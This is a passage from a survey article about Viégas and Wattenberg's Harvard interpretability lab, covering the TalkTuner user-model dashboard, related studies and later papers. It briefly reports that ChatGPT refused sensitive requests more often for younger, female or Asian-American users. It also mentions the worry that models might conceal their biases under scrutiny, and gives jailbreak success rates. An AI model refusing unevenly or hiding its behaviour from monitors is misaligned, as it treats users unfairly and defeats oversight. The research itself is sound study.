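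Participants liked having control, especially when the dashboard was wrong about them. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use the controls in future at 6.00 on average and their wish to see the user model at 6.11. Five said, without being asked, that they preferred the buttons to writing longer prompts.

Five participants also said they were uncomfortable watching a chatbot infer their demographics, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poorer user might not like having to set their own status to "low". But a participant who had felt misunderstood by the chatbot said she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it" than have the user model stay invisible. These reactions come from a small, highly educated group in supervised sessions, so they are limited evidence of how other people would respond or whether anyone would keep using the dashboard.

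### Stereotypes and real users

In 2025 Viégas and Wattenberg led a workshop on the policy implications of the TalkTuner dashboard with Jonathan Zittrain, faculty director of the Berkman Klein Center. According to the center, one of the main questions was where the risk of reinforcing bias or enabling misuse might outweigh the benefits of transparency.

Zittrain had tried the dashboard for an article in The Atlantic that May, and Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* quotes his example. When he asked for a baby-shower gift, the dashboard showed him as a young, middle-class woman. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the dashboard changed to upper-class and the chatbot suggested Gucci Baby. Then he wrote that the baby was his boss's and that he would be coming by subway from the factory where he worked. The dashboard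 changed to working-class and male, and the chatbot suggested a practical blanket.

The example shows what using the dashboard is like, but it is weaker evidence than the Hawaii answer. Zittrain changed the conversation each time, so his words could have changed the gift directly, regardless of what the user model contained. One Slashdot reader objected to calling such correlations "beliefs" because the word suggests intent. Zittrain himself had said that people "might anthropomorphize" with the term.

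Weaver lists four concerns from the workshop: some probes may reflect stereotypes more than insight, simple displays may hide the system's complexity, models might learn to conceal their biases under scrutiny, and malicious users might exploit dashboards.

Viégas and Wattenberg had anticipated the last two in their 2023 essay. On misuse, they compared the readout to a speedometer, which is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to see how fast a car can go. They thought a readout would help against a hostile model because it would give the user information that the model might not have. But they left open whether a model could learn to fool the readout, and suggested only a social norm against telling an AI its own internal state. This is a weak defence because it relies on every user following the norm.

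The workshop also produced three proposals: to study real conversations as well as synthetic ones, to give users access to the traits that a chatbot infers about them, and to create policy incentives for companies to open their models. In their 2025 version of the essay, Viégas and Wattenberg add the argument that speed limits depend on speedometers, and that society will struggle to agree on limits for AI systems without instruments that show people what is happening inside them.

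Weaver's article differs from the paper on two points. It lists race among the attributes, though TalkTuner does not measure race, and it says the chatbot became more accurate as it dealt with more users. In the study, accuracy rose within each conversation as the user wrote more. The difference matters for privacy because the article's version would mean the system used what it learned from one user to make inferences about the next.

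Other researchers have tested the worry about stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that TalkTuner's training conversations convey the user's identity mostly through stereotypes, so they can't be used to measure how much of the model's inference is stereotyping. In their own 14,000 conversations, they controlled what users said about themselves separately from the topics users raised. They trained their probes only on the users' introductions, where a user might state their age, for example.

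All three models they tested inferred users' demographics, especially gender and race, from stereotypical foods, hobbies and other topics. Sometimes these cues overrode what users had said about themselves. In one case, a man stated his gender and then discussed clothing design, and the model treated him as a woman. Steering the activations towards the stated identity largely corrected such errors. This result supports the case for TalkTuner's controls, although the study criticises the data behind the tool's probes.

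The workshop had called for real conversations, and these raised a harder problem for the dashboard. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used more than 34,000 conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own demographics. Linear probes on two newer models mostly beat simple baselines, but not by enough to be useful. Their best scores were around 70 out of 100 when choosing between two groups and around 40 with all groups included. The researchers conclude that demographics are "not clearly linearly represented".

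They also asked the models for advice at the end of each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342, but the salaries recommended in individual conversations could differ by $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did.

TalkTuner's near-perfect probe scores are therefore largely due to its data, since gender is easy to read from a conversation written to display it. But the 2026 study does not show that LLaMa2Chat lacks a user model, because it tested other models and read the activations at the end of the conversation, much as TalkTuner's control probes do. Chen and colleagues had run their own check on human writing, using five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. The reading probe identified gender with a balanced accuracy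 of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the control probe, so it clearly matters where and how a researcher reads the activations. TalkTuner has no comparable check on a large body of human text for age, education or socioeconomic status.

### A similar idea at MIT

The TalkTuner study had no control group of people who never saw the dashboard. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) reports a study at the MIT Media Lab that included such a group. According to its project page, the paper was accepted at a 2026 conference on user interfaces. The interface it describes displays something closer to the system model. Before the user starts talking to a chatbot, the interface predicts the chatbot's personality from its system prompt, the standing instructions that set its behaviour.

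For each trait, such as empathy or sycophancy, they had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions under opposite instructions and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. The result is a direction $b$. If $a$ is the list of activations at the end of a user's system prompt, the raw score is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

which measures how far the prompt points in the direction of the trait. After rescaling the scores, the interface shows them in a circular chart.

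Eighty people recruited online each wrote a prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted the chatbot's traits. About half then saw the chart. The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than they scored.

"Misjudged" may be too strong, because the researchers compared people's predictions with scores from the activations, not with what the chatbots said. In validation tests, those scores tracked empathy well but sycophancy only moderately. Karny and colleagues also warn that converting participants' ratings to the scores' scale may have exaggerated the errors. For every trait, people who predicted more of it did tend to have chatbots with higher scores.

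Participants who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards than the control group did, 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042). This result is fragile because it was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. If the increase in trust is real, it is not obviously good, because there is no evidence in the study that they had become better judges of their chatbots.

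The chart did not change what people built either. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, against 1.58 in the control group, and the finished chatbots had similar personalities. Yet the people who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy and the ten minutes of chatting too short. Participants also had no equivalent of TalkTuner's buttons, so they could only try to improve a score by rewriting the prompt. One participant explicitly asked for honesty, saw that the chart showed little of it, and then got false information from the chatbot. The researchers propose direct controls over the traits as a next step.

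## Members, collaborators and later research, 2024 to 2026

Twelve people wrote the TalkTuner paper, but coauthorship does not establish lab membership. The best evidence of membership comes from the websites and CVs where Bau, Li, Lee, Chen and Yeh describe their positions. For several others, the main source is the people page of CHARM, Harvard's new Center for Human-driven AI Research and Methods, as of 21 November 2026. That page does not name its students' advisers.

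| Person | Connection to the lab | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Postdoc with Wattenberg, 2021 to 2022 | Assistant professor at Northeastern University since 2022 |
| Kenneth Li | Doctoral student until May 2025 | None listed since graduation |
| Catherine Yeh | Doctoral student since 2022 | Still in the lab in August 2026 |
| Yida Chen | Doctoral student, probably since fall 2022 | Harvard doctoral student in November 2026 |
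| Andrew Lee | Postdoc from September 2024 | Researcher at Goodfire by November 2026 |
| Shivam Raval | Co-author of TalkTuner | Harvard doctoral student in November 2026 |
| Trevor DePodesta | Co-author of TalkTuner | Harvard doctoral student in November 2026 |
| Hanspeter Pfister | Co-adviser of Li | Head of Harvard's separate Visual Computing Group |

The table leaves out two frequent co-authors. Aoyu Wu worked on AttentionViz and TalkTuner, and Oam Patel shared first authorship of the truthfulness study with Li. Author lists do not include positions, so either could have been a student, a postdoc or a visitor.

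Bau had just finished a doctorate at MIT when he arrived, with a thesis called *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, so Wattenberg had an interpretability specialist with him from his first year at Harvard. Bau co-wrote the Othello study and kept publishing with the founders after he left. He also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a $9 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation that lets researchers study the internals of very large models.

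Wattenberg, Viégas and Pfister advised Li. In his dissertation, *Mechanistic Control of Language Models* (2025), Li argues that anyone who wants to control a language model rigorously should first understand how it works inside. Two of its four case studies are the Othello and truthfulness work. The other two are about long conversations, in which, according to Li's website, a chatbot stops following its system prompt within eight rounds. One used the decay of attention to make system prompts more stable, and the other used representations of users to improve planning over several turns. The website, last updated in the month he graduated, lists no later job.

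Chen began in the fall after he graduated from Bucknell University. He does not give the year, but it was after a 2022 conference published one of his papers and before AttentionViz was released in May 2023. Some of his other projects are closely related to the lab's two main topics. One found controllable representations of three-dimensional geometry inside a model that generates two-dimensional images, much as Othello-GPT represents a board that is not in its input. Another, from 2024, found that ChatGPT refused requests for sensitive information more often when the user was younger, female or Asian-American.

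Before becoming a postdoc, Lee had worked with Wattenberg on the "mine and yours" correction to the Othello study and on a study of toxicity. A paper he wrote with both founders and Melanie Weber, on the geometry of language models' word embeddings, was one of four out of 418 to win an outstanding-paper award at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. His CV still listed the Harvard post as current in April 2026. By November CHARM listed him as a former postdoc working at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

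### Toxic data that makes toxicity easier to remove

Developers usually filter toxic text out of a language model's training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (May 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether filtering still makes sense when the developer will later adjust the model to be less toxic. In an earlier study with Wattenberg, Lee had found that such adjustments bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text rather than remove it. Li, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the mechanism survives anyway, a model with a clearer representation of toxicity might be easier to control.

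Their argument depends on superposition. A network usually represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, and steering along one of them disturbs others. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A feature's entanglement score is 0 when its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. The researchers tested the idea on a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, where at least one feature must score 0.43 or more. Features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled. As the researchers added examples, these features became less entangled, and their scores fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

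The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on the same amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for its lack of restrictions, in proportions from 0 to 25%. Probes on the attention heads of the 25% version recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, than probes on the clean version. The gain was small, but the number of very accurate heads also grew, which matters because inference-time intervention acts only on the most accurate heads.

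They steered 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. An automatic tool rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP). The table compares the clean version with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. "Error" is the prediction error on ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% 4chan | Error, clean | Error, 10% 4chan |
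|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan version was more toxic than the clean version. It was less toxic at every strength of steering, but comparing the two at the same strength overstates its advantage, because medium and strong steering also raised its prediction error more. In a fairer comparison, between versions with similar prediction errors, the 4chan version was still much less toxic on ToxiGen. Weak steering lowered its score to 16.25 with an error of 2.65, while the clean version only got down to 19.82 with an error of 2.88. On RTP the advantage was much smaller and disappeared with heavier steering, where the 4chan version scored 14.28 with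 an error of 2.85 and the clean version scored 13.33 with an error of 2.88.

The better evidence comes from an experiment without steering. The researchers trained both versions further with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones. The 4chan version then scored 27.45 for toxicity on ToxiGen, against 38.86 for the clean version, and 13.02 on RTP, against 29.67. Their prediction errors were almost equal, at 2.73 and 2.71. The benefit was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, at less than three points on either collection.

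They also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan version and 46% on the clean one. The difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues tested a small model trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so their claim to give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data is too strong. They themselves advise developers to find the right proportion of toxic data by experiment. In their models, toxicity under steering rose again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data. The benefit also lasts only while the steering or later training stays in place, so anyone who obtained the unadjusted model would have a more toxic one than filtering would have produced.

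### Maps learnt from a prompt

Li and Chen changed a model's representations through its training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* that a long prompt can change representations without further training.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. They generated a sequence by moving at random between neighbouring words and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. The prompt contained nothing else about the grid. For each word, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the latest stretch of the sequence and plotted the averages in two dimensions. As the sequence grew, the points formed the grid.

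Words arranged in a ring also formed a ring in the model's representations. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, where the researchers had put them.

To measure this without relying on pictures, they used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

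Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly, as one would expect if the model formed the map first and then used it. The timing alone does not prove this, but in a preliminary test, editing the activations along the plotted directions did affect the model's accuracy.

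The model might also have been copying, that is, looking up what had come next to the current word earlier in the sequence. If a graph has $n$ words and each is equally likely to appear, the chance that a given word has appeared in a sequence of length $l$ is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

A model that only copied would improve along this smooth curve, but Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then suddenly much faster. The copying curve still did not fit when it required two earlier appearances. The turning point came later for larger grids. Park and colleagues compare it to percolation, in which randomly added links suddenly connect most of a network, but they call the analogy "still loose" because their graphs were too small to test it.

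Familiar meanings were harder to replace. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled order on a ring, the usual order still dominated the model's activations, and the new order appeared only in weaker directions. Even so, the model learnt to follow the new order.

Collaborators outside the lab did most of the work on the study. Park, from a Harvard physics programme supported by the company NTT, discovered the ring. Lee suggested the grids, connected them with earlier work on world models, and ran the energy measurements and interventions. Wattenberg proposed alternative explanations to test. Access to Llama's activations also came from outside the lab, through Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric.

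A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), confirmed that the activations generally come to match the map as the prompt grows. It also found that models struggle to use the map after a few intervening words of instruction. Vafa and his co-authors had found a similar problem in networks trained on Othello.

### Why a model attends to a word

AttentionViz showed which queries and keys lie close together, but not why. The attention score for a pair of words is a single number that many different features of the words could have produced. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026), Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg offered a way to separate these features.

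Suppose a prompt states that the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z, and then asks where the jam is. A model could find the answer by the word "jam", or by remembering that jam was in the second pair. To isolate one of these features, the researchers collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from many prompts, some in which the feature matches and some in which it does not, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

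Each term is a table of how strongly each component of the query is associated with each component of the key. The subtraction cancels anything the two sets of prompts share. A standard decomposition of the remaining table gives the directions that represent the feature and shows how many there are.

In Llama-3.1-8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. The researchers then swapped these parts of the keys between the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either feature moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps in random directions had almost no effect.

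They also examined heads that Bau's group at Northeastern had described, which pick out the members of a category from a list, such as all the fruits. Each of the five categories they tried needed only one direction. Swapping keys within the space of those five directions moved some but not all of the attention from one category to another, so the heads also use something the method did not find.

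The method can also split a single attention score exactly into a part due to order, a part due to the word and a remainder, because the score depends linearly on the query. The remainder is useful because few interpretability methods measure how much of a model's behaviour they leave unexplained. The method's main weakness is that researchers must choose in advance which feature to look for. In experiments on small networks, it also miscounted dimensions when the network had squeezed two features into too little space.

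The paper gives both founders' affiliations as Harvard and Google DeepMind, with a note that they did the work entirely at Harvard. According to the acknowledgements, the founders funded some of the lab's research with a grant from OpenAI and support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

Wattenberg and Lee also worked with a wider group on *Into the Rabbit Hull*, an eleven-author study of the concepts inside an image model called DINO. ML Anthology's *Wattenberg, Martin* lists it among the papers of a leading 2026 conference.

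### Visualization, and the lab in late 2026

The lab continued to work on visualization. In January 2025 Yeh was working on Story Ribbons, which she described as "reimagining story visualization techniques with large language models". rankdblp's publication list, *Catherine Yeh*, shows a 2025 preprint and a 2026 article in a visualization journal, both by Yeh, the two founders and four others. The list omits titles, but these are probably the finished project. Story Ribbons uses a language model to help make visualizations, rather than visualizing the model as AttentionViz did. This is closer to the founders' work before they turned to AI.

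Students also published on related subjects without the founders. CHARM's *Publications* includes Yeh's Vidmento, a tool for making video stories with generative AI, and a system by Raval and two co-authors that changes a visualization by steering the embeddings behind it along chosen concepts. Both appeared in 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

CHARM is a new center. Boles (2026), in *How to reject mediocrity*, an interview for the Harvard Gazette published on 23 November, names its co-founders as Elena Glassman, Krzysztof Gajos and Finale Doshi-Velez, all computer science professors at SEAS. Glassman said the center aims to "build people up" and contrasted this with products that make people faster but may erode their skills. This is close to Viégas's aim of giving ordinary users more control over AI. The center's members include people who helped to build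 TalkTuner.

CHARM's people page lists Chen, Raval and DePodesta as doctoral students and Pfister as faculty. It omits Viégas and Wattenberg without giving a reason, which does not show that either founder had left Harvard or that CHARM had absorbed the lab. The page also omits Yeh, although the center's publication list includes her work. In August 2026, the Kempner Institute's page *Catherine Yeh* placed her in the Insight + Interaction Lab, with both founders as her advisers. A month later, the institute still listed Viégas as a Harvard professor.
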